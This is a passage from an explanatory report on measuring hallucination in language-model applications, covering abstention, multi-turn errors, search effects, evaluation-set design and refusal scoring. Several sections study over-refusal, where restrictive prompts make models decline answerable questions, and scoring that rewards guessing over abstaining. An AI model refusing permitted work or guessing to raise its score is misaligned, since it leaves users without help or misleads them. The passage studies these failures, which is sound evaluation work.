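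Checking for sufficiency is more precise than checking for relevance. Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as a rater, agreed with the human labels on 93% of Joren and colleagues' 115 examples. But declining to answer whenever the passages are insufficient also loses correct answers. On the larger benchmarks, the strongest models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, partly from memory and partly by guessing when there were few possible answers. The loss would probably be smaller for a support assistant, whose model is unlikely to have memorized the company's warranty terms.

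Joren and colleagues reduced this loss by combining the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its confidence. The developer can then choose how many questions the system answers. In some settings, the combination made the answers over 10% more accurate than using confidence alone, but it gave no benefit for Gemma on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require several facts.

The simplest remedy is to tell the model when to decline. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote an instruction describing the situations in which a model should not give a definite answer. It increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly raising the share of abstentions that were unwarranted. They doubt that it solves the underlying problem, though. An instruction to reject invented features also does little good if the model cannot recognize them.

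Training a model to decline questions can make it decline less often and hallucinate more. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 questions, and replaced the answer with "I don't know" for 400 whose passages were insufficient to answer them. After training, the model declined 2.2% of questions on MuSiQue, down from 11.8%, and its hallucination rate rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The other 1,600 examples had answers, which probably taught the model to answer more often.

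Developers can handle failed tools and missing attachments with ordinary code instead of relying on the model's judgement. If the order database returns an error, the code can show a fixed message before the model writes anything. The system loses almost no correct answers this way, because the model had no order data to work with.

Dasu and colleagues recommend a similar check for code, which looks up each package name in the public registry. This would catch many fabrications but not all. For example, MiniMax-M2.7 recommended a package called `pywfm` for reading oscilloscope files, but the real `pywfm` has an unrelated purpose. In 18% of the hallucinated responses about things that did not exist, the code used only real packages and the false claim was in a comment, a name or the explanation, where a registry check would not find it.

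## How do long conversations, wording and web search change the rate?

A system can hallucinate more often in production even on subjects it handled well in the demonstration. The presenter asks one complete, clearly worded question at a time, and the search finds the right page. Customers give details over several messages or ask questions that contain a mistake, and some searches return pages that contradict each other.

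To measure the effect of conversation length, wording or web search, researchers have to change that condition while keeping the model and the questions the same. A comparison between two different sets of questions is weaker evidence, because one set may be harder.

### Details that arrive one at a time

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated conversations in which 15 models received the same task details either all at once or in pieces over several turns. Across six kinds of task, the models performed 39% worse on average when the details came in pieces.

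Most of the loss was in reliability. The models could still do many of the tasks, but their results varied much more from one attempt to the next. When a model made a mistake, it generally did not recover. For example, a customer tells the support assistant that a heater won't start, and the assistant assumes it is the most popular one and explains how to reset it. Two messages later the customer mentions that the heater is discontinued, but the assistant keeps giving instructions for the popular one.

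The 39% figure is a drop in task performance, not a rise in hallucination. A program that crashes or a summary that omits a point lowers the score even if it contains no false statement. In the heater example, though, the early assumption leads directly to false instructions.

Later work suggests that the models have the necessary ability but fail to use it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the loss in performance to models misinterpreting what users mean, and their method for reducing this mismatch recovered a significant part of the loss. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models to respond to details given piecemeal as they would if they had seen them all at once. Each model was its own teacher, with no help from a stronger model. The trained models, which had 3 to 14 billion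 parameters, reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. Chen and colleagues report that even frontier models show the gap, so such training is not yet universal.

A developer who cannot retrain the model can have the assistant ask for the product's model number before it gives any instructions.

### Errors over several turns

A benchmark released in February 2026 measures hallucination in three-turn conversations. It has 950 opening questions about court cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A language model playing the user reads each answer and writes the next question. The models under test have to cite a source for every factual claim.

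For the first three subjects, an automated grader checked up to five claims per response in 100 conversations per subject. It searched the web for each cited source and read the full text where it could, including PDFs. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source did not exist, any detail of the citation was wrong, or the source did not fully support the claim. For programming, the rate was measured per response, based on false installation steps, imports and function calls.

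The hallucination rate rose from turn to turn in conversations about court cases, research papers and medical guidelines, but fell in conversations about programming. The makers think it fell because the programming conversations usually began with a request to build something and then narrowed to fixing one function, which left the model less to invent.

They attribute the rise on the other subjects to models building on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the conversation the model reads before each answer. The conversations about research papers provide some direct evidence for this, since GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of the 166 incorrect references from its first answers. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated only 10 of 256, so copied references can explain few of its later errors, but it may still have built on a mistake without citing the same paper again.

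The later questions may also have been harder. The model playing the user had instructions to ask specific follow-ups, and a specific question about a court case is more likely to be about something obscure. So the benchmark does not show that conversation length by itself causes hallucinations. A controlled test would ask the third question in a new conversation, with any context it needs, and compare the answers.

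Without search, GPT-5 Thinking hallucinated on 47% to 87% of the cited claims in the three-turn benchmark, depending on the subject, compared with 1.1% to 3.7% of its claims on LongFact and FActScore. This gap is not evidence about length either, because the three-turn benchmark has more obscure subjects and a much stricter definition, which counts a real case with the wrong year in its citation as a hallucination. It is also a stress set, which its makers designed to be difficult.

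Even a modest tendency to build on mistakes can noticeably raise the response-level rate. Suppose the support assistant answers 6% of rare documented questions falsely, but 50% of those that come straight after a false answer, perhaps because it is still describing the wrong heater. In a conversation of three such questions, the expected rates are:

- first answer: 6%
- second answer: 0.06 × 50% + 0.94 × 6% = 8.6%
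- third answer: 0.086 × 50% + 0.914 × 6% = 9.8%

The questions are equally hard, and a test using only opening questions would measure a rate of 6%. The share of conversations with at least one error is 1 − 0.94³ = 16.9%. The assistant's tendency to build on its mistakes doesn't change this share, because the extra errors all occur in conversations that already contain one.

### Simulated users and real ones

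Both the February benchmark and the experiments by Laban and Hayashi used simulated users. Real people can change the outcome more than the number of turns does. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a randomized trial in which 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios, named possible conditions and decided what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home.

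| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group. Hallucination doesn't explain most of the 60-point gap in naming conditions. The model mentioned a relevant condition in roughly seven conversations out of ten, so more than half of the gap arose when users overlooked that suggestion or chose another one. The rest arose in conversations where the model never mentioned a relevant condition, often because the user had left out important symptoms, and an incomplete answer in those cases isn't necessarily false.

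Some responses contained false information. In one conversation, a model advised calling Australia's emergency number, which does not work in the UK. But the trial measured people's decisions, not the share of false statements, so it gives no hallucination rate. It also tested models from 2024.

Bean and colleagues found that tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures. A language model playing a customer will probably describe a faulty heater more completely than a real customer would, so simulated conversations may miss some of the errors caused by vague descriptions.

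### Wording

Jung and Gonen's test of invented terms is also a controlled test of leading questions. The Gemini models erred far more often when the question assumed a term existed than when it asked whether the term existed. A developer who tests the support assistant with "Does this heater have a night mode?" could greatly underestimate how often it misleads customers who ask how to turn night mode on.

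Search does not reliably correct a false assumption. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 254 difficult questions, including about 11 with false premises. Without search, none of the four models tested on the false-premise questions answered any correctly. With search, DeepSeek-R1 got two right and GPT-4.1 got one, while o3, which was tested only with search, got three. Eleven questions are too few to estimate a rate, and the researchers revised each one until several models failed on it.

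The evidence on paraphrase is less direct. Reddy and Karmakar found that indirect descriptions lowered accuracy on average, but they did not measure hallucination.

Typos may matter less, at least when the intended word is obvious. In the study by Dasu and colleagues, models hallucinated far less often on misspelled package names than on invented ones. But the two kinds of names were in different requests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a typo. To measure that, a developer would have to send the same request with and without the typo.

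A typo can do more damage in an application that uses retrieval. If a customer gets one digit of a model number wrong, a keyword search may return nothing, or return the manual for another product, as in the battery example.

### When web search helps

Web search usually lowers the hallucination rate, as it did on ChatGPT-like prompts in OpenAI's system cards. On the three-turn benchmark, it cut Claude Opus 4.5's average rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, the lowest of any configuration in the original tests. GPT-5.2 Thinking's average fell from 53.8% to 38.2%. The opening questions were the same with and without search, but the follow-ups could differ because they depended on earlier answers.

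These averages combine three claim-level rates with one response-level rate, so the separate results are more informative.

| Subject | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases (claims) | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers (claims) | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines (claims) | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
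| Programming (responses) | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |

Search greatly reduced hallucinations about papers and guidelines. The rate rose slightly for Opus on programming and for GPT-5.2 on court cases, but with samples of this size, increases of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The table is better evidence that search sometimes fails to help than that it increases hallucinations.

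Search was better at fixing citations than at fixing what the models wrote about the sources. On research papers, it cut the share of Opus's claims with a nonexistent or incorrect reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still lacked full support in the cited source. For GPT-5.2 Thinking with search, the figures were 6.4% and 51.6%. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the search results, so they could find a paper without being able to check its details. A developer who checks only that the links work would miss most of these errors.

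### When search results conflict or do not help

Pham and colleagues designed their 254 questions so that a search would return conflicting or unhelpful pages. For one question, the system must name the company that most recently passed a market value of $1 trillion for the first time. A weak system finds an article about Berkshire Hathaway reaching that value in August 2024 and stops searching, although Broadcom reached it that December.

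| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 37.8% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.8% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | 11.0% |

In this controlled comparison, search halved DeepSeek-R1's accuracy. GPT-4.1 mini answered only five fewer questions correctly with search. GPT-5's gain may be overstated, because the researchers tested it after publishing the questions and could not stop it from finding them online.

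Search lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 32.9% to 15.2% on questions whose answers never change, apparently because the results made it miss questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. On questions whose answers change within a year, accuracy rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%. The harm was about the same whether the search results conflicted or contained no correct answer.

Some of DeepSeek-R1's drop in accuracy may come from more unanswered questions rather than more hallucinations. The grader marked answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and DeepSeek-R1 left questions unanswered more often than GPT-4.1 or o3 did.

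Accuracy also depends on how a system searches. The GPT models in the table used ChatGPT's built-in search, while DeepSeek-R1 received Google results pasted into its prompt. When Pham and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pasted results too, its accuracy was 14.6%, slightly below its score without search. DeepSeek-R1 did better, at 18.9%, with a method that splits the question into smaller ones and searches for each. A model that benefits from search in its maker's chatbot may therefore not benefit from it in a developer's application.

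Retrieving more pages can make answers less accurate. In another controlled test, Pham and colleagues gave models one document with the answer, mixed with others that looked relevant but did not help. With the answer document placed first, GPT-4o mini answered 24.0% of questions correctly when there were 12 unhelpful documents, 6.3% when there were 20 and 3.9% when there were 30. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%. Some errors had other causes, since the larger GPT-4.1 answered just 48.0% of questions correctly when it received the answer document alone.

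The support assistant could have a similar problem as the company grows. A demonstration might use the manuals for ten products. With 300 products, many manuals will contain nearly identical pages on resets and batteries, and a search for one product will return pages about several others. The hallucination rate could rise even if every page is correct and customers ask the same questions as before.

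## How is an evaluation set built to cover all kinds of query?

An evaluation set is a collection of queries that a team runs through its application to find errors, with a description of what a good response to each would do. To cover all kinds of query, the support assistant's team needs to start from what customers actually ask, then add difficult cases that are too rare to turn up in a modest sample. If the team only writes single, complete questions from ten products' manuals, its set will miss the errors that come from similar manuals, vague wording and long conversations.

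### Two sets with separate results

A representative sample of real queries gives the hallucination rate, and a stress set of difficult cases exposes failures. The team should report the two results separately.

Suppose the assistant hallucinates on 5.6% of 400 representative queries and 20% of 200 stress queries. The combined rate is 10.4%, almost twice the production rate. If the team adds 200 more stress queries of the same difficulty, the combined rate rises to 12.8%, although the assistant hasn't changed.

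The combined rate can fall while the assistant gets worse for customers. Suppose a change halves the errors on the original 200 stress queries by fixing problems that almost never occur in production, but raises the rate on common questions from 1% to 2%. The production rate rises from 5.6% to 6.2%, while the combined rate falls from 10.4% to 7.5%.

A team with only one evaluation set often mixes representative and stress queries gradually, by adding each failure that customers report. The opposite mistake is to move failures out of the representative sample into the stress set. About 22 of the 400 representative queries produce hallucinations, and removing them would reduce the measured rate to zero, so the team should copy them to the stress set instead.

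For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested for factual errors on conversations that users had flagged, as it had for GPT-5.5. It used a uniform sample of ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would produce forbidden content. OpenAI did not publish an overall rate of factual errors from the uniform sample, so the card does not show how often the model gets facts wrong in ordinary use.

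The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, across the larger population of similar questions. A stress set can only provide benchmark accuracy, because nobody knows what population its queries represent.

### Step 1: Collect real queries

Once the assistant is in use, the team can draw queries at random from its logs. The team should save the earlier messages and any attachments with each query, so that the test reproduces what the assistant received. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance on automated testing from a network of nine countries and the European Union, similarly recommends that tests of a customer-facing application resemble real use in prompt format, interaction style and complexity.

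The team should also record which queries it leaves out. OpenAI's uniform sample excluded conversations with images or other media, and conversations from users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so the results apply only to the remaining traffic.

Before launch there are no logs, and other records may be scarce too. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, a report on a pilot programme in Singapore that tested companies' applications, found that historical data were limited in most cases. The support assistant's team could combine several substitutes:

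- Searches on the company's website show how often customers look for each product, but they are short and contain no follow-up questions.
- Support tickets describe real problems in customers' own words, but customers who solved an easy problem themselves never wrote one.
- A pilot provides queries typed into the assistant itself, though staff and volunteers may know the products better than most customers do.
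- Public collections of chatbot conversations, such as WildChat, contain typos, vague requests and long exchanges, but few questions about this company's heaters.

The team can also ask people what they would want to know. For *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) studied a chatbot that answers administrative questions at a faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology. They asked students which questions about their studies they had recently needed answered, and collected 322 distinct queries from 89 students.

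Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 such queries before launching any system that uses retrieval. That is enough to reveal a large gap in an evaluation set. If 12% of queries are out of scope, the chance that 50 random queries include none is about 0.2%. But a sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of missing a class that makes up 1% of traffic, and it is far too small to estimate a hallucination rate.

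Logs and tickets also record what happened after each query, but these outcomes are unreliable as labels. When GitHub tested its system for finding passwords in code, it found that an alert dismissed by a developer was not always a false alarm. The developer might have replaced the password, accepted the risk or needed to clear the alert to continue working. GitHub therefore treated such labels only as evidence and recommends reviewing the important and ambiguous cases by hand. In customer support, a closed ticket may likewise mean that the customer gave up.

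### Can a language model write the queries?

A model can cheaply write thousands of questions from a company's manuals. To test how well such questions stand in for real ones, Kucia and Gawlik used Google's Gemini Notebook to write 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents.

| | Model-written questions | Students' queries |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
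| About class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| About the academic calendar | 0% | 7.5% |
| About thesis procedures | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| Without a single page that answers them | 0% | 49% |

The last row matters most for hallucination. Almost half of the students' queries, but none of the model-written questions, needed live data or personal details or were too ambiguous to match to one page. A chatbot should often respond to such queries by asking for more information, declining to answer or handing over to a person.

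Having the model write more questions would not have closed the gap. A random sample of 165 of its questions already covered 93% of the categories in the full set, so the rest mainly added questions about other documents.

Kucia and Gawlik also compared three search setups, though they did not measure hallucination. The setup that did best on the model-written questions put the right page in its top five results for 89.6% of them, but for only 52.7% of the 165 student queries that had a right page. A faster setup scored 54.5% on those student queries. The difference is only three queries, so it is safer to conclude that the setups worked equally well for students and that the model-written questions favoured a slower one than to conclude, as Kucia and Gawlik do, that the ranking reverses. Always returning the five most requested pages, whatever the question, would also have scored 54.5% on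 the student queries.

The students' queries may be unusually short, because people put less effort into a survey than into a conversation. But in *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) found that real queries to the Danish National Encyclopedia's question-answering system were short too. Queries in its logs averaged 7 words, compared with 10 to 20 for model-written ones.

Hussain and Nielbo wanted to know how often the system needs a language model to expand or rewrite a query before searching, which is slow and expensive. Judging by the model-written queries, over 90% of queries need this help. But ordinary search found sources for 72.2% of real queries, leaving 27.8% that needed it. The gap is smaller in a more direct comparison, because ordinary search found sources for roughly 60% of the model-written queries that Hussain and Nielbo had shortened to keywords.

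In the Warsaw study, model-written questions made search look better than it was, while in the Danish study they made ordinary search look worse. Because the errors went in opposite directions, a team cannot correct for them with a standard adjustment.

This is a reason to doubt one piece of advice in IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator. The kit suggests using generated data to expand a small set of examples into a representative dataset. A team can make a model write the right number of questions in each class, but their wording and difficulty may still be unrealistic.

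Model-written queries belong in the stress set, where they don't need to match traffic. They can cover manuals that customers rarely open, or provide many versions of a known failure. GitHub used them to fill gaps with cases that had several password-like strings, placeholders or missing context.

### Step 2: Sort the queries into strata

Five properties of a query are especially likely to affect the hallucination rate or the harm an error does: how common its subject is, whether the system can answer it, the length of the conversation, the language, and how serious a mistake would be. If the team divided each property in two and used every combination, it would have 32 strata, and a sample of 400 queries would put an average of only 12 or 13 in each. It is more practical to use a few strata and label each query with the other properties.

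The support assistant's four classes are based on subject frequency, answerability and conversation type. The team needs a rule for queries that fit more than one class, such as a vague question about a discontinued heater. It could check whether a query is out of scope, then whether it is ambiguous or multi-turn, and finally whether its subject is rare, and assign the query to the first class that matches. The team should set the boundary between common and rare subjects before seeing any test results.

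The categories should come from real queries, not from the manuals' table of contents. Kucia and Gawlik developed theirs from the students' queries and then applied them to the model-written questions. If they had developed them from the model-written questions instead, they would have had no category for the academic calendar.

To decide whether a query is answerable, a labeller has to look through the manuals without relying on the assistant's own search. If that search misses the page about a discontinued heater's battery, a labeller who relies on it will mark a question about the battery as unanswerable. The test will then score the assistant as correct for declining a question it should have answered.

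### How much traffic is of kinds not yet seen?

Within each stratum, the team can label queries more finely by kind, such as "battery for a discontinued product" or "refund after a partial return". Suppose 36 of the 400 representative queries are each the only one of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate, which also gave the share of missing birthdays in the training-data example, is then 36/400 = 9%. About nine of the next 100 queries should be of kinds absent from the 400, and the team can check this by labelling another 100.

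The estimate has a margin of error. If f₁ kinds appear once and f₂ kinds appear twice among n queries, an approximate standard error is

√(f₁(1 − f₁/n) + 2f₂) / n

With 15 kinds that appear twice, the standard error is √(36 × 0.91 + 30) / 400, or about 2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 13%.

The estimate also depends on how the team labels queries. If the team labels all battery questions as one kind, fewer kinds will appear only once and the estimate will fall, even though the traffic is the same. A reasonable rule is to separate two kinds when they call for different responses or are likely to fail for different reasons. The estimate also assumes that the queries are a random sample and that customers' interests stay the same, so it can't predict the questions that will follow a product launch.

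Unseen kinds of query do not bias the hallucination rate measured on the representative sample, because the rare kinds that happen to appear in a random sample stand in for those that don't. But if the team bases its stress queries only on the kinds it has seen, the stress set will not cover the kinds that make up about 9% of customer queries.

### Step 3: Write down the expected behaviour

For each item, the team writes what the assistant should do before seeing what it does. Five labels cover most cases.

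| Expected behaviour | Example | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "How do I reset my password?" | Gives the steps from the help page |
| Answer in part | "How do I clean my heater, and is your competitor's easier to clean?" | Explains the cleaning and declines the comparison |
| Ask | "How long is my warranty?" | Asks which product the customer has |
| Decline | "What does your competitor charge for this?" | Explains that it has no information on other companies' prices |
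| Hand over | "Why does the app keep disconnecting from my heater?" (an undocumented fault) | Passes the conversation to a person |

Some items have more than one acceptable response. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) sets out criteria for six kinds of unanswerable request as part of UAEval4RAG, a tool for testing systems that use retrieval. Under these criteria, if a request lacks a necessary detail, the system may refuse, ask the user a question or give an answer that considers several possibilities. If a user asks a text-only system for a photo, the only acceptable response is a statement that it cannot provide one.

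The other kinds of query are false premises, nonsense, unsafe requests and questions that the documents do not answer. The six kinds do not cover failed tools or out-of-date pages, so the support assistant's team would need to add queries that test for both.

UAEval4RAG can also write unanswerable requests for any collection of documents. For most kinds of request, a language model reads a randomly chosen passage, writes a request and explains why it is unanswerable. A model then checks the request against the definition. For questions that the documents don't answer, the tool finds recent news on related subjects, writes questions from it and checks that the passages retrieved for each question don't contain the answer. This check can miss an answer in a passage that the tool did not retrieve, just as a labeller who relies on the assistant's search can.

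Three of the researchers reviewed 100 generated requests for each of two document collections and found that 92% matched the definitions. At that rate, a team that generates 70 unanswerable items should expect five or six that don't match, so it should read them all.

People also have trouble writing out-of-scope queries. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) describes CLINC150, a dataset of short requests to a virtual assistant, such as moving money between accounts. It has 22,500 requests that match one of 150 supported tasks and 1,200 that match none. When the researchers asked paid workers for requests outside the 150 tasks, only about 69% of the responses qualified. Without careful checking, almost a third would have been mislabeled.

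CLINC150 also shows why out-of-scope queries need a separate result. Larson and colleagues tested systems that predate today's chatbots. The most accurate matched over 96% of supported queries to the right task, but none recognized more than 66% of out-of-scope queries.

Support staff should help write the test questions as well as check them. Norman and colleagues developed 64 questions on voting and medicine. A political consultant helped write the voting questions, while the researchers wrote the medical ones themselves and a physician supplied diagnoses. The researchers concluded that hallucination measurements are not valid unless experts take part from the beginning.

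### Step 4: Pair each unanswerable item with an answerable one

An assistant that declines every question would get a perfect score on a set of unanswerable questions. To prevent this, the team can pair each unanswerable question with a nearly identical answerable one. For example, it can ask how to turn on night mode for each of two similar heaters, only one of which has that feature.

If passing a pair requires answering the answerable question correctly and declining the unanswerable one, an assistant that always answers or always declines scores zero. An assistant that chooses at random whether to answer each question, and is right whenever it answers the answerable one, would pass a quarter of the pairs.

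Peng and colleagues' results show how much a one-sided test can mislead. They tried three prompts with GPT-4 on a document collection called MuSiQue:

| Prompt | Acceptable responses to unanswerable requests | Correct answers to answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 61.7% | 49.0% |
| Restrictive | 85.8% | 44.0% |
| Most restrictive | 88.0% | 16.0% |

A team that tested only unanswerable requests would choose the most restrictive prompt, gaining 2.2 percentage points on those requests over the restrictive prompt but losing 28 points on answerable questions. The answerable questions were not near-copies of the unanswerable ones, so a system might have told them apart by style or subject. Pairing each unanswerable question with a nearly identical answerable one makes that harder.

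One of the two ways to make a pair is to change the question, as in the night mode example. IMDA recommends near misses like this for finding the limits of what an application will refuse. For example, a tester could ask a flight-booking assistant to book a hotel or cancel someone else's ticket.

The other way is to keep the question and change the documents. *Know Or Not* (2025) presents a tool from Singapore's government technology agency, tested on questions about four areas of public policy, including immigration and health insurance. The tool builds questions from a collection of documents, then removes facts one at a time to see whether the model still tries to answer. The question is worded the same with and without the fact, so any change in behaviour comes from the missing information. The team must check that no other page contains the removed fact. A model may also be able to answer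 from its training data, though this is unlikely for the details of a small company's heaters.

### Step 5: Hold items back and refresh them

The team should keep the whole representative sample and about half of the stress set for a fair final test, and not use them when adjusting the assistant's prompt and search.

When the data is divided, closely related items have to stay in the same part. Larson and colleagues put all of a worker's in-scope requests in either the training data or the test data, because one person's requests tend to be similar. They divided the out-of-scope requests by the task description that had prompted them. For the support assistant, both halves of a pair should stay together, as should all queries from one customer.

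Copying a failed query from the representative sample into the stress set creates a similar problem. Once the team has fixed the assistant for that query, its result in the representative sample is no longer a fair one. The team should draw a new representative sample for each major release, which also keeps up with changes in what customers ask. It can keep most of the stress set so that results remain comparable, and add new failures to it. Whenever items change, the team can run the old and new versions of the assistant on the same new items to see whether a change in the results comes from the assistant or the test.

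NAAIMES also recommends keeping questions or answers private, which makes them less likely to end up in the training data of later models.

GitHub reran its evaluation after each meaningful change and recorded the versions of the prompt, model and dataset. It tested prompt changes separately from model changes to see which had caused an improvement. The final system produced 95% fewer false alarms on the test dataset while still finding enough of the real passwords and keys to meet a limit GitHub had set in advance. The 95% figure may be slightly too high, because GitHub had repeatedly used error analysis on its test cases to improve the system. GitHub treated the result as a reason to run an experiment with real users, not as proof of how the system would behave in production.

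### A blueprint with 600 items

The support assistant's team could divide 600 items as follows. "Pairs" means that half of the items are unanswerable or lack something the assistant needs, and the other half are their answerable counterparts.

| Set and stratum | Items | Expected behaviour | Source | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative: common, documented | 240 | Answer | Random draw from logs | Estimate the rate on most traffic |
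| Representative: rare, documented | 80 | Answer | Same draw | Estimate the cost of failed searches |
| Representative: out of scope | 48 | Decline or hand over | Same draw | Measure the largest source of errors |
| Representative: ambiguous or multi-turn | 32 | Ask, or answer using earlier messages | Same draw, with full conversations | Include errors that build up over several turns |
| Stress: outside the product's remit | 30 (15 pairs) | Decline; answer the counterpart | Near misses written by support staff | Find the limits of what the assistant refuses |
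| Stress: missing from the manuals | 50 (25 pairs) | Hand over; answer the counterpart | Tickets, and questions whose answers the team removes from the manuals | Find invented answers |
| Stress: false premise | 30 (15 pairs) | Decline and correct the premise; answer the counterpart | Model-written questions, checked by staff | Find instructions for features that do not exist |
| Stress: missing detail, attachment or tool result | 30 (15 pairs) | Ask or hand over; answer the counterpart | Real queries with one element removed | Find guesses about missing information |
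| Stress: rare products with similar names | 30 | Answer from the right manual | Old tickets and rarely opened manuals | Find confusion between products |
| Stress: corrections late in a conversation | 30 | Answer using the corrected detail | Pilot conversations and scripted ones | Find answers that keep an early mistake |

The representative sample has the same mix of queries as production traffic, so its overall error rate needs no adjustment. At the assistant's usual error rates, it should contain about 22 faulty responses, 12 of them to out-of-scope queries. If the team wants more detail on a small stratum, it can sample that stratum more heavily and weight the results by each stratum's share of traffic. In the stress set, the team should favour questions where a mistake could have serious consequences, such as those about electrical safety or refunds.

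Each stress row has at least 30 items, the minimum that IMDA suggests for a narrow topic; it suggests 100 to 200 for a wider one. Samples of these sizes are enough to reveal common failures but not to rule out rare ones. If the assistant handles all 15 false premises correctly, its error rate on similar questions could still be as high as 18%, by the same calculation used for the 30 clean answers in a demonstration.

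Detecting very rare failures takes far more prompts than a team can write by hand, and more than IMDA's guidance indicates. IMDA states that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts, but a sample of that size would contain at least one failure only about 63% of the time. Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts.

IMDA also recommends deciding what counts as a pass before testing, so that the team isn't tempted to move the threshold after seeing the results. The support assistant's team might accept a hallucination rate of up to 6% on the representative sample but refuse to launch if the assistant responds to even one stress item with instructions that could give a customer an electric shock.

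## How should refusals be scored alongside answers?

When an evaluation set includes questions that the support assistant should decline, the score has to count refusals as well as answers. The hallucination rate alone is not enough, because a system that declines every query never hallucinates. Accuracy, the share of queries answered correctly, is not enough either, because a system can raise it by guessing whenever it does not know the answer.

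Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. O4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

### Three denominators

An evaluator can divide the number of wrong answers by three different totals:

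- All queries: how often does someone who asks a question get a false answer?
- Attempted queries: when the system gives an answer, how often is it false?
- Queries not answered correctly: when the system fails to give the right answer, how often does it give a false one instead of abstaining?

The table applies all three to the two small models and to two other models from the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI used the first of the three in that card.

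| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all queries | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 40% | 42% | 89% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 31% | 74% | 35% |

Which model looks best depends on whether wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions or only of those the model answered. The small gpt-5-thinking-nano gave fewer wrong answers than gpt-5-thinking, but only because it declined most of the questions. When it answered, it was wrong about three times out of four. A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs the error rate among answered questions, and gpt-5-thinking has the lowest of the four models.

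### Reading AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses the third denominator. Its prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident. A grader then sorts the responses into c right, p partly right, i wrong and a abstentions, and *AA-Omniscience* defines two measures:

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The current version of AA-Omniscience, v1.1, has 3,000 questions. The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

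| Model and reasoning effort | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on the benchmark and also the highest hallucination rate in the table, at 57%. That rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly, which were 21% of the total. It gave a wrong answer to 57% of those, or about 12% of all questions.

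Low rates are also easy to misread. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, presents 4.2% as how often the model hallucinates on factual questions. Voss also places Carbon among the models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly, so its wrong answers would be at most 4.2% of the remaining 55%, or about 2.3% of all questions.

Hallucination rates from the two versions of the benchmark are not interchangeable. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon on the original version. A month later, its rate on v1.1 was 4%, though its accuracy had barely changed. For v1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed some questions, added others and revised those that were ambiguous or erroneous. Faulty questions may explain the drop, since a few answers wrongly marked as false make a large difference to the rate of a model that makes few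 real errors.

### Why accuracy-only tests reward guessing

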